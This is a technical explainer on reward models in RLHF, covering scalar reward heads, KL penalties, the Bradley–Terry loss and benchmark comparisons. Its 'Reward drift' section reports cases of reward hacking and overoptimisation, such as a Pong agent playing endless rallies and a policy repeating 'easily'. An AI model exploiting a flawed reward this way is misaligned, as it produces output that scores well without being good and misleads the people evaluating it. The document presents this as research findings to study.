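# Scalar reward heads and KL penalties in language model training

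## Training a language model on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for one. Human judges compare responses to the same prompt. Engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons so that it gives any response a single number. They then adjust a second model, the policy, so that its responses score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the method with the success of that release.

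The score only approximates what the judges wanted. It is learned from tens of thousands of comparisons between texts of a fairly narrow kind, and it can be badly wrong about other kinds of text. Training therefore usually subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed model, in most cases a copy of the policy from the start of training. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

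### Tokens, hidden states and policies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, from that token and the ones before it. The last layer's vector is the final hidden state. It has 1,280 entries in the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

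The language-model head sits on top of the last layer and turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining sets the weights by making the true next token more probable across a very large body of text. The layers below the head form the backbone. A reward model keeps the backbone and replaces the language-model head with a reward head, a linear layer with one output.

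The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt and y for the response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability a language model gives a response is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. If it gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and then the second a probability of 0.2, the two together have a probability of 0.1. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt. This distribution is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the probability of each action in each situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the entire response is the action. Lambert explains that this makes each episode much shorter than is usual in reinforcement learning, since it consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

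A policy's probability distribution over continuations is too large to write out in full. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had GPT-2 continue passages of fiction by 24 tokens, a length that allows more than 10¹¹² possible continuations. The probability of any one continuation is easy to compute, so researchers study a policy by drawing samples and computing how probable each one was.

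### The three stages

The standard form of the pipeline comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to produce the human data.

In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model is trained to predict those answers token by token. It learns to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. This method is expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer to imitate. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for going beyond supervised fine-tuning, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

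In the next stage, the contractors rank several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained to predict which response they preferred. The reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model with a new reward head, so it does not have to learn language from the rankings alone.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. It samples responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restricts how far a single update can move the policy. That restriction is relative to the policy just before the update, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, a frozen language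 model that is usually the supervised one.

| Stage | Training prompts for InstructGPT | What trains | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000, with written answers | the pretrained language model | nothing |
| Reward model | 33,000, with rankings of responses | the reward model, usually backbone and head together | the supervised model that supplies responses |
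| Reinforcement learning | 31,000, with no human labels | the policy, plus PPO's value network, which predicts the reward to come | the reward model and the reference model |

The choice of reference model varies. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues measured distance from the pretrained model, and most runs had no supervised stage in between. The reward model can also be retrained. Ouyang and colleagues note that the last two stages can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and then a new policy, although most of their comparisons came from supervised models. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a single run of reinforcement learning. They found the system hard to debug and the quality of the labels hard to control, and concluded that it would be better to collect comparisons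 in batches and freeze the reward model between them.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. These figures reflect the combined effect of all three stages, so they do not isolate the learned reward's contribution.

By 2026 the RLHF pipeline had become one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Lambert groups RLHF with instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer, for instance in mathematics. A learned reward is still useful for style and other preferences that can't be checked this way.

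### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference model ρ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the reference model does:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and the policy gives them 0.5 each. The policy's probability is therefore twice the reference model's for "yes" and two-thirds of it for "no". The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.693 and −0.405. Weighting each logarithm by the policy's probability for that answer gives a KL divergence of 0.5 × 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.405 = 0.144 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

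The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, even though the log ratio for a single answer can be negative. Its value also depends on which distribution is used for the average. In the same example, averaging over the reference model's answers, with its probabilities in the numerator of the ratio, gives 0.131 nats. This is the forward KL, and the version averaged over the policy's answers is the reverse KL. The gap between them can be much larger. If the policy never said "no", the reverse KL would be ln 4, or 1.386 nats, but the forward KL would be infinite because the reference model would still sometimes say "no". The penalty in RLHF is normally the reverse KL, which needs only the responses the policy already produces during training.

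The log ratio for a longer response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. In their experiments with human judges, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to hold the policy at 10 nats when training it to write cheerful continuations, and at 6 nats for vivid description. Ten nats means that a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which averages out to a factor of only about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

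### History

KL penalties were used to train sequence models before learned rewards were. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded the network for following hand-written rules of composition. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero. A network trained on the rules alone chose notes that were essentially random according to the frozen copy's probabilities. The learned reward came from work on games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long, and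 with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward in the robot tasks. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) combined the KL penalty and the learned reward with a pretrained transformer. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style, but with 60,000 comparisons on summarisation it mostly learned to copy sentences from the source, which the labellers liked. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their labellers, gathered 64,832 comparisons and trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. This result separates the effect of the learned reward from that of supervised training better than the InstructGPT figures do.

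### Reward drift

Reward drift occurs when a reward model's score no longer agrees with the real quality of a response. It can begin in the policy or in the reward model.

Reinforcement learning changes the text that the reward model has to score. The reward model was trained on comparisons of responses from earlier models, and as the policy moves away from those models, its responses become unlike any in that training data. Training will then push the policy toward whatever responses the reward model overrates. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they fitted the reward predictor only to comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. Because Pong has its own score, the failure of the learned reward was clear. They fixed this by continuing to collect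 comparisons as the agent changed.

Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy for positive sentiment without a KL penalty, using a classifier of Amazon reviews instead of human judges. The policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Drift was not the only cause, since the classifier judged only sentiment and the experiment relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

Drift can also begin inside the reward model. Fitting it usually changes the backbone as well as the head, using far less data than pretraining did. The hidden states may lose distinctions learned in pretraining that aren't needed to fit the comparisons. The score can then be wrong on ordinary text, even if the policy has hardly changed. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with a closely related problem by giving the value network its own transformer, because updates to shared weights risked "partially destroying the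 pretrained policy" early in training. Since their case involved damage to a policy, it is evidence that training a new scalar output can harm the layers beneath it, but not of how often this happens to reward models.

Research papers rarely use the term "reward drift". They mostly use the terms "overoptimisation", where further gains in the score come with lower real quality, or "reward hacking", where the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation when they weakened the KL penalty far enough. Both terms describe what the policy does with a faulty score, and neither refers specifically to damage to the reward model's hidden states. The KL penalty doesn't address any such damage either, because it restrains only the policy and applies after the reward model's weights have been fitted and fixed.

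## How the reward head turns a hidden state into one number

The reward head is the only part of a reward model that a language model does not already have. To score a response, a program joins the prompt and the response into one sequence of tokens and runs it through the backbone, which produces a final hidden state at every position. The head takes one of those vectors, usually the one at the last token. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

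r = w · h + b

The reward head multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by the matching entry in a list of weights w, sums the products, and adds a single number b, called the bias, to get the score r. For example, take a hidden state with three entries, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and b = −0.1. The products are 0.2, −0.12 and 0.6, which sum to 0.68, and adding the bias gives a score of 0.58. A real head does the same calculation with a thousand or more entries. It applies no further function to the result, so the score can be any real number.

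The input must include the prompt as well as the response because the same answer can suit one question and not another. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reconstructs the OpenAI code behind the 2019 experiments, describes joining the two for both the reward model and the policy's value head.

In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the reward head has 1,280 weights and one bias, less than two millionths of the model's parameters. The language-model head has 1,280 weights for each of 50,257 tokens, or 64.3 million in total.

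The head's weights define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a response lies. To score summaries for accuracy, for example, the head needs the backbone to place accurate summaries further along that direction than inaccurate ones. This is why engineers usually train the backbone together with the head. The bias cancels out of the difference between two responses' scores, so engineers can use it to set which score counts as zero.

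### Which token the head uses

With causal attention, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that position. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the hidden state at "is" does not depend on "Sydney", so a score computed there could not reflect the mistake. Only the hidden state at the last position depends on the whole response.

The code often applies the head at every position and discards most of the results. OpenAI's 2019 style experiments used prompts of 64 tokens and responses of 24, so the program computed 88 numbers for each prompt and response and kept the last. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's later summarisation work and prints these numbers for one summary. They start at −4.87, stay negative for nearly the whole text, and reach 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at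 the end-of-text token. Only this last number is used as the score and fitted to human judgments, so a dip in the middle is not evidence that the word there made the summary worse.

The end token is a natural place to take the score because it comes after the whole response. Some developers add a token just for this purpose. Huang and colleagues report a remark by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's newer GPT systems take the reward at a dedicated token.

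Padding makes the last token harder to find. Programs score responses in batches and fill shorter sequences to a common length with padding tokens, which carry no text. A common shortcut for finding the last real token is to count the real tokens and subtract one, since positions start at zero. This works if the padding is on the right. But if three padding tokens come before five real ones, the real tokens occupy positions 3 to 7, and the shortcut gives position 4, which holds the second real token. The head still returns a number, but it reflects only the first two real tokens.

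This bug was still present in a biomedical language model in 2026, when *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, a change to Hugging Face's transformers library, corrected it. The model's head had been returning "silently wrong" outputs. An earlier change, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, had already replaced the shortcut in the library's other models of this type. The sample code in Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* uses the same count, so it needs padding on the right.

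Generating text in batches requires left padding so that all the prompts end at the same position. Huang and colleagues padded on the right when they fitted the reward model and padded the prompts on the left during reinforcement learning. When the padding was handled correctly, the choice of side changed the scores of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only about 0.0005 on average.

Many programmers also reuse the end token as the padding token. A program that looks for the first padding token and steps back one place then skips the real end token and takes the score from the word before it. In *When training Llama for sequence classification*, a user on Hugging Face's forum asks whether "last token" in the library's documentation means the end token or the final word. Reusing the token also causes a problem in supervised fine-tuning. The training program ignores padding, so it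 ignores the end token too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token for this reason.

A response that is cut off at the length limit has no end token. Its score is undefined, since the reward model has only been fitted at end tokens. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule, giving −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

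Whether −1 is a punishment depends on the scale of the other scores, though. In one example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model gave −3.4 to a supervised model's finished summary and −1.7 to the human-written one. On that post, a policy writing at the supervised model's level would have scored higher by never finishing. The rule works once the policy usually scores well above −1. Their trained policy scored 2.9 on the same post.

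### Starting weights

Unlike the backbone, the reward head has no earlier version to copy, so it starts with random weights. OpenAI's code draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and sets the bias to zero. For d = 1,280, the standard deviation is about 0.028. The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results, so if the entries are around one in size, the starting scores have a spread of about one. The summarisation paper leaves out the square root, which would make the starting scores about 36 times smaller. Huang and colleagues and Hugging Face both treat this as a typo because the code has the square root.

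Researchers have copied different language models to make the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues put the random head on the original language model, and went back to that model with a new head each time they retrained. Stiennon and colleagues started from the model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries, which therefore had some training on the task. Huang and colleagues did the same.

The model that a reward model starts from can decide whether reinforcement learning works. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 different reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Reward models that started from the same line of models as the policy mostly worked well. Those that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, often failed to improve the policy, even when they had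 scored near the top on tests of accuracy. Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not remove the difference. Results were also worse when the prompts used to fit the reward model didn't match those used in reinforcement learning. The experiments don't establish why the starting model matters so much, but they show that a reward model that is good in general may work poorly for a particular policy.

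### The value head

PPO needs a second linear layer with one output, called the value head. At each token, it predicts how much reward the policy will collect before the response ends. PPO makes a token more probable when the response does better than predicted, and less probable when it does worse. In one summary from Huang and colleagues, the reward model gave 4.5 at the end token, while the other tokens received only small amounts from the KL penalty. If the value head had predicted 3 partway through, the rest of the response would have earned about 1.5 more than predicted.

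The value head has the same shape as the reward head, but its output is meaningful at every token. The reward head stays frozen during reinforcement learning, while the value head must keep learning from the policy's responses because its predictions go out of date as the policy changes. For example, the same half-written answer has a higher expected reward once the policy has learned to finish it well.

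OpenAI's 2019 code set the value head's weights to zero, so it initially predicted zero everywhere. Stiennon and colleagues instead initialized the whole value network as a copy of the reward model, and Huang and colleagues did the same. The copied network also produces the meaningless mid-response numbers described above, so its initial predictions are negative for most tokens. Huang and colleagues still recommend copying because, they say, it improves the policy's first updates. The benefit presumably comes from the backbone, which has already learned to tell good summaries from bad ones.

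### One network or several

The policy, the reward model and the value network all process the same text, so a shared backbone with a separate head for each is a natural design. Ziegler and colleagues tried sharing one between the policy and the reward model, hoping that a single pass through the network would serve both and that a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit.

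The researchers tried several times to use one network for both the reward model and the policy, but none of the attempts worked. The reward model had at most 60,000 labelled samples to learn from, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes, about 33 times as many. To maintain the reward model's performance throughout policy training, they would have had to go over the labels many times, and it would have overfitted to them. They normally used each label only once to avoid this. Separate networks avoid the problem but use more memory. Huang and colleagues note that PPO typically has to hold three or four models in memory at once.

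Lambert describes a milder form of sharing that did work, in the verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 to check solutions to school mathematics problems. These models learned to label solutions as correct while still training on next-token prediction. Their head had only two parameters, a gain and a bias applied to the outputs of the existing language-model head. But the second task was ordinary text prediction, so the network did not have to adapt to a policy that was itself being rewarded. Later work mostly dropped the joint training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* that the tension between the two tasks also appears in newer designs that compute rewards from a generative model's own token probabilities.

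### What one number leaves out

The hidden state in the example above, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), scored 0.58. The hidden state (2.0, −1.2, 0.0) also scores 0.58, so the two cannot be distinguished by their scores. A hidden state with 1,280 entries can move in 1,279 independent directions without changing its score.

Reducing a response to one number loses some information about its quality. One summary may be accurate but miss the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. A labeller choosing between them has to weigh these flaws against each other, and the score doesn't show how they did so. Ziegler and colleagues found that such trade-offs made consistent labelling hard even for honest labellers. When two of them each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. A middling score might therefore mean that everyone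 finds a response mediocre, or that readers are evenly divided over it.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on overall choices between summaries. Their labellers also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but the team used these ratings only to evaluate the policies. The policies trained on human feedback improved most clearly on coverage.

**Several attribute scores.** An obvious remedy is to give the head several outputs, with one for accuracy, another for coverage and so on. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how to weight them. If the weights are fixed, the head has gained less than it seems:

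0.7 (w₁ · h + b₁) + 0.3 (w₂ · h + b₂) = (0.7w₁ + 0.3w₂) · h + (0.7b₁ + 0.3b₂)

The right-hand side is also a single-output head. Separate attributes can still help during fitting, because each gets its own labels, and they let engineers see why a response scored badly. But a single linear head could produce the same final score unless the weights change with the prompt, for example by counting accuracy more heavily for a medical question than for a poem.

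The reward head can also predict a distribution of plausible scores instead of a single value. One way is to output quantiles, such as the scores that 10%, 50% and 90% of judgments should fall below. A wide spread signals disagreement or uncertainty. The training algorithm has to turn the distribution back into one number, and if it takes the average, a divisive response gets the same reward as a safe one with the same average.

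Lambert distinguishes two kinds of reward model that score points within a response, which can help locate a mistake in a long piece of reasoning. An outcome reward model applies the head at every token and predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct. Its labels come only from the final answer, so sound reasoning with a slip at the end gets the same label as reasoning that is wrong from the first line. A process reward model scores the end of each reasoning step, typically classifying the step as correct, neutral or incorrect. This requires a label for every step, which is much more expensive than checking an answer. Chen and colleagues describe recent efforts to score single tokens instead of steps.

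A generative judge keeps its language-model head and writes its judgment as text. Developers usually instruct it to compare two answers, briefly explain its reasoning, and then name the better one. Because the judge can work through a problem before deciding, it can catch errors that a single pass might miss. Developers can also change its standards by editing the instructions. However, it takes more compute than a scalar reward head because it has to generate text for each judgment.

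### How the alternatives compare

RewardBench 2 can be used to compare these designs. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One part, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on this part if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gap between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. Malik and colleagues report the following scores, among others, in percent.

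| Model | Output | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | one score | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | language-model judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language-model judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | predicted distribution | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
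| Claude Opus 4 | language-model judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | one score | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

The best model on the list is an 8-billion-parameter backbone with an ordinary scalar head. It beat judges many times its size, even though Malik and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for each generative judge and reported the better result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead in mathematics, where writing out the working should help most, but well behind on Focus, which tests whether a response is on topic. The table is a poor guide to how today's judges would do, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are 2025 models with much stronger successors.

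The backbone and the training data seem to affect a reward model's average score a good deal more than whether its head has one output or several. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which predicts quantiles, averages 76.7, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a single-score model of the same size and base family, averages 75.8. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 73.1, and its successor, Version 2, averages 84.1 with the same size of backbone and the same kind of head. Giving Version 2 a Qwen3 backbone of equal size lowers its average by nearly six points.

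The 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores 88.3 on the Ties questions, ahead of both Gemini and Claude, so the Ties scores don't show that a single number forces a model into arbitrary preferences. A judge that only names a winner has more trouble with these questions because it cannot rate two answers as equally good. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests judges that follow written grading criteria, has its judges choose the best of four responses and leaves out the Ties questions because they don't fit that format.

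A reward model also needs more than benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and performance on those tasks. The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning, where reward models from the same lineage as the policy produced policies of about the same quality, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

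### Changing the pretraining instead of the head

If the backbone matters more than the head, it may make sense to prepare the backbone better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called POLAR. POLAR keeps a linear head with one output, placed on a dedicated reward token, but gives the model a reference response to the same prompt in addition to the prompt and the candidate response. The score measures how closely the candidate resembles what the reference's writer would have written.

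This allows pretraining without human judgments. The researchers sampled responses from many language models and trained the reward model to score a pair of responses higher if both came from the same model than if they came from different models. They then trained it on human preferences, using prompts with three ranked responses. The best response served as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-best above the worst.

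On a test of human preferences, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the better response to science and technology questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best of five existing reward models. The test suited POLAR because it supplied the top-ranked response as the reference. The researchers also tried giving the reference to the other models and kept whichever result was better, but those models had never been trained to use one.

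The reinforcement learning results are more informative, because the researchers removed the components one at a time. Their policy, an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 model, started with an average of 56.5 over 20 benchmarks. An ordinary scalar reward model fitted to the same human rankings raised this to 59.7. Adding the reference raised it to 60.8, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2. So about half of the gain came from a conventional reward model, and most of the rest came from the pretraining. Training the policy to imitate the references directly gave 56.4, which is no improvement, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain.

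Without the pretraining, the reward model did about as well at predicting human preferences but was clearly worse at training a policy. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' findings. POLAR's main practical drawback is that, unlike an ordinary reward model, it needs a good reference response for every training prompt.

### Where scalar heads are still used

Scalar heads remain common where a program has to score many responses, especially in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained each summarisation policy on a million episodes, and a scalar head scores each one in a single pass without generating text. Other uses, which Malik and colleagues list, include choosing among several sampled answers and filtering training data. Lambert describes the linear head on the last token as the most common way to build a reward model. Current software supports this design directly. For example,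 vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes a version of GPT-2 with a scoring layer on the last token.

Even systems that take their reward from checking answers may contain a scalar head, since PPO uses one to predict the reward.

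## Fitting the reward head to human comparisons

Fitting adjusts the head's weights, which start out random, and usually the backbone's weights too, until the responses people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings, though these would be more direct than comparisons. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

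### The Bradley–Terry loss

A comparison shows only which response won, so engineers need a rule that links two scores to each response's chance of winning. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). For example, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four.

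A reward head can output negative numbers, so the model uses eʳ as the strength. Lambert then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen response's strength:

P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The best-fitting scores make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of those probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the result into something to minimise. Each comparison contributes:

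loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 11.5 | 10.5 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the gap between them. Doubling both scores doubles the gap, which makes the prediction more confident and lowers the loss if the preferred response already scores higher. When the other response scores much higher, the loss is close to the size of the gap. A gap of 5 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 5.007, while the same gap in the right direction gives a loss of 0.007.

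### How the gradient reaches the head and the backbone

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected is −(1 − σ(Δ)), where 1 − σ(Δ) is the probability the model assigned to the labeller preferring the rejected response. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, this probability is 0.269. Had the labeller made the opposite choice, it would have been 0.731, and training would have corrected the scores almost three times as strongly.

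With a linear head, Δ = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), and the chain rule gives three gradients:

- for the head's weights w: −(1 − σ(Δ)) (h_chosen − h_rejected)
- for the chosen hidden state: −(1 − σ(Δ)) w
- for the rejected hidden state: +(1 − σ(Δ)) w

A training step moves the head's weights against the gradient, turning them toward the direction from the rejected hidden state to the chosen one. The chosen hidden state moves along w, which raises its score, and the rejected one moves the opposite way. These shifts come from changes to the backbone's weights, which receive the hidden states' gradients through backpropagation. The bias gets no gradient because it cancels out of Δ.

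The head from the earlier example has weights w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3). If the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is (1, 0, 2), the reward gap is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to about (0.427, 0.1, 0.354). With the backbone unchanged, this increases the gap to 1.13 and the predicted probability of the human's choice to 0.757.

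Liu and colleagues point out that if the backbone stays frozen, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on differences between hidden states. When the backbone is trained too, much of the growth in the scores seems to come from the backbone. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted reward models on four backbones of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The length of the head's weight vector stayed close to one, its expected starting value, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses kept growing.

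That distance also affects how much the model learns from each pair, since the gradient for w is proportional to it. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that two pairs with the same prediction error can therefore get very different corrections. In one of their examples, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single letter, which makes one of them wrong. The hidden states of such pairs tend to be close together, so the reward model gets its weakest corrections on distinctions that are already hard for it.

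### Comparing more than two responses

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses, which spreads the cost of reading the prompt over more options. With b for the chosen response, their loss is:

loss = −ln [e^r_b / (e^r₀ + e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃)]

The equation printed in their paper lacks the minus sign, evidently a misprint, because minimising it as printed would drive the probability of the chosen response toward zero. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the others 0.5, 0 and −0.5, its predicted probability is 0.579 and the loss is 0.546. Gradient descent raises the chosen score with a strength of 0.421 and lowers the others with strengths of 0.213, 0.129 and 0.078, so the highest-scoring of the other responses is lowered most.

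Picking the best of four responses leaves the order of the other three unknown. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that shuffling them separately into the data made the reward model overfit. Ouyang and colleagues instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Starling's developers used another method, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

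### What the comparisons leave open

Comparisons depend only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Each prompt can have its own zero point, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 2 and a response to another scores 1, that is no evidence that the first response is better.

This does not affect the ideal policy, since adding a constant to every response to a prompt raises or lowers all their rewards equally. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that the offset stops being a constant when each token or reasoning step has its own reward, because it carries over into later steps. The zero point also matters when engineers mix in fixed scores, such as the −1 for unfinished responses.

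The scale is less arbitrary, because disagreement among labellers can determine it. If 73% of labellers prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is 1. If 90% do, the best gap is 2.2, and if they are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats noise as a temperature that divides the gap. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so labellers who got a pair right 90% of the time would get it right 75% of the time.

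*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that, for a reward with several weighted components, choices determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature. The paper separates the two by making the weights sum to one. An ordinary reward model in effect sets the temperature to one, so the scale of its scores depends on the noise in the labels. Two reward models could rank every response identically and still have different scales because one team had less consistent labellers. The noise can be considerable. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their contractors' choice among four responses only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

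Training length also matters. Most pairs have only one label, and a large model can memorise it. Once it has, it can always lower the loss further by widening the gap. The scale then depends on when training stops and on any regularisation (extra terms or settings that constrain the model). Lambert describes a single epoch, or one pass through the data, as the most common practice. With one pass, each update comes from labels the model has not already fitted. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 5,000 comparisons in batches of eight, which gave only about 600 updates.

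### Why β depends on the scale

The policy's training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Doubling every score gives:

2 × average score − β × KL = 2 × [average score − (β/2) × KL]

Doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, because multiplying the whole objective by 2 does not change which policy is best. If two reward models differ only in the scale of their scores, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first and 1 for the second, then β = 0.1 with the first is equivalent to β = 0.025 with the second.

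*IncentRL* (2026) draws the same conclusion for a related penalty, noting that β = 1 does not represent the same balance between the two terms in every setting. Published values of β are therefore hard to compare unless the papers also give the scale of the reward. Adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target avoids this problem because β then adapts to the reward's scale.

Even when the reward scale is fixed, though, the effect of a given β depends on the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. By the paper's formula, making 90% of the policy's answers valid takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model gives valid answers 10% of the time, about 0.45 if it does so 50% of the time, and an infinite β if it already does so 90% of the time. The paper recommends choosing the target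 percentage and calculating β from it.

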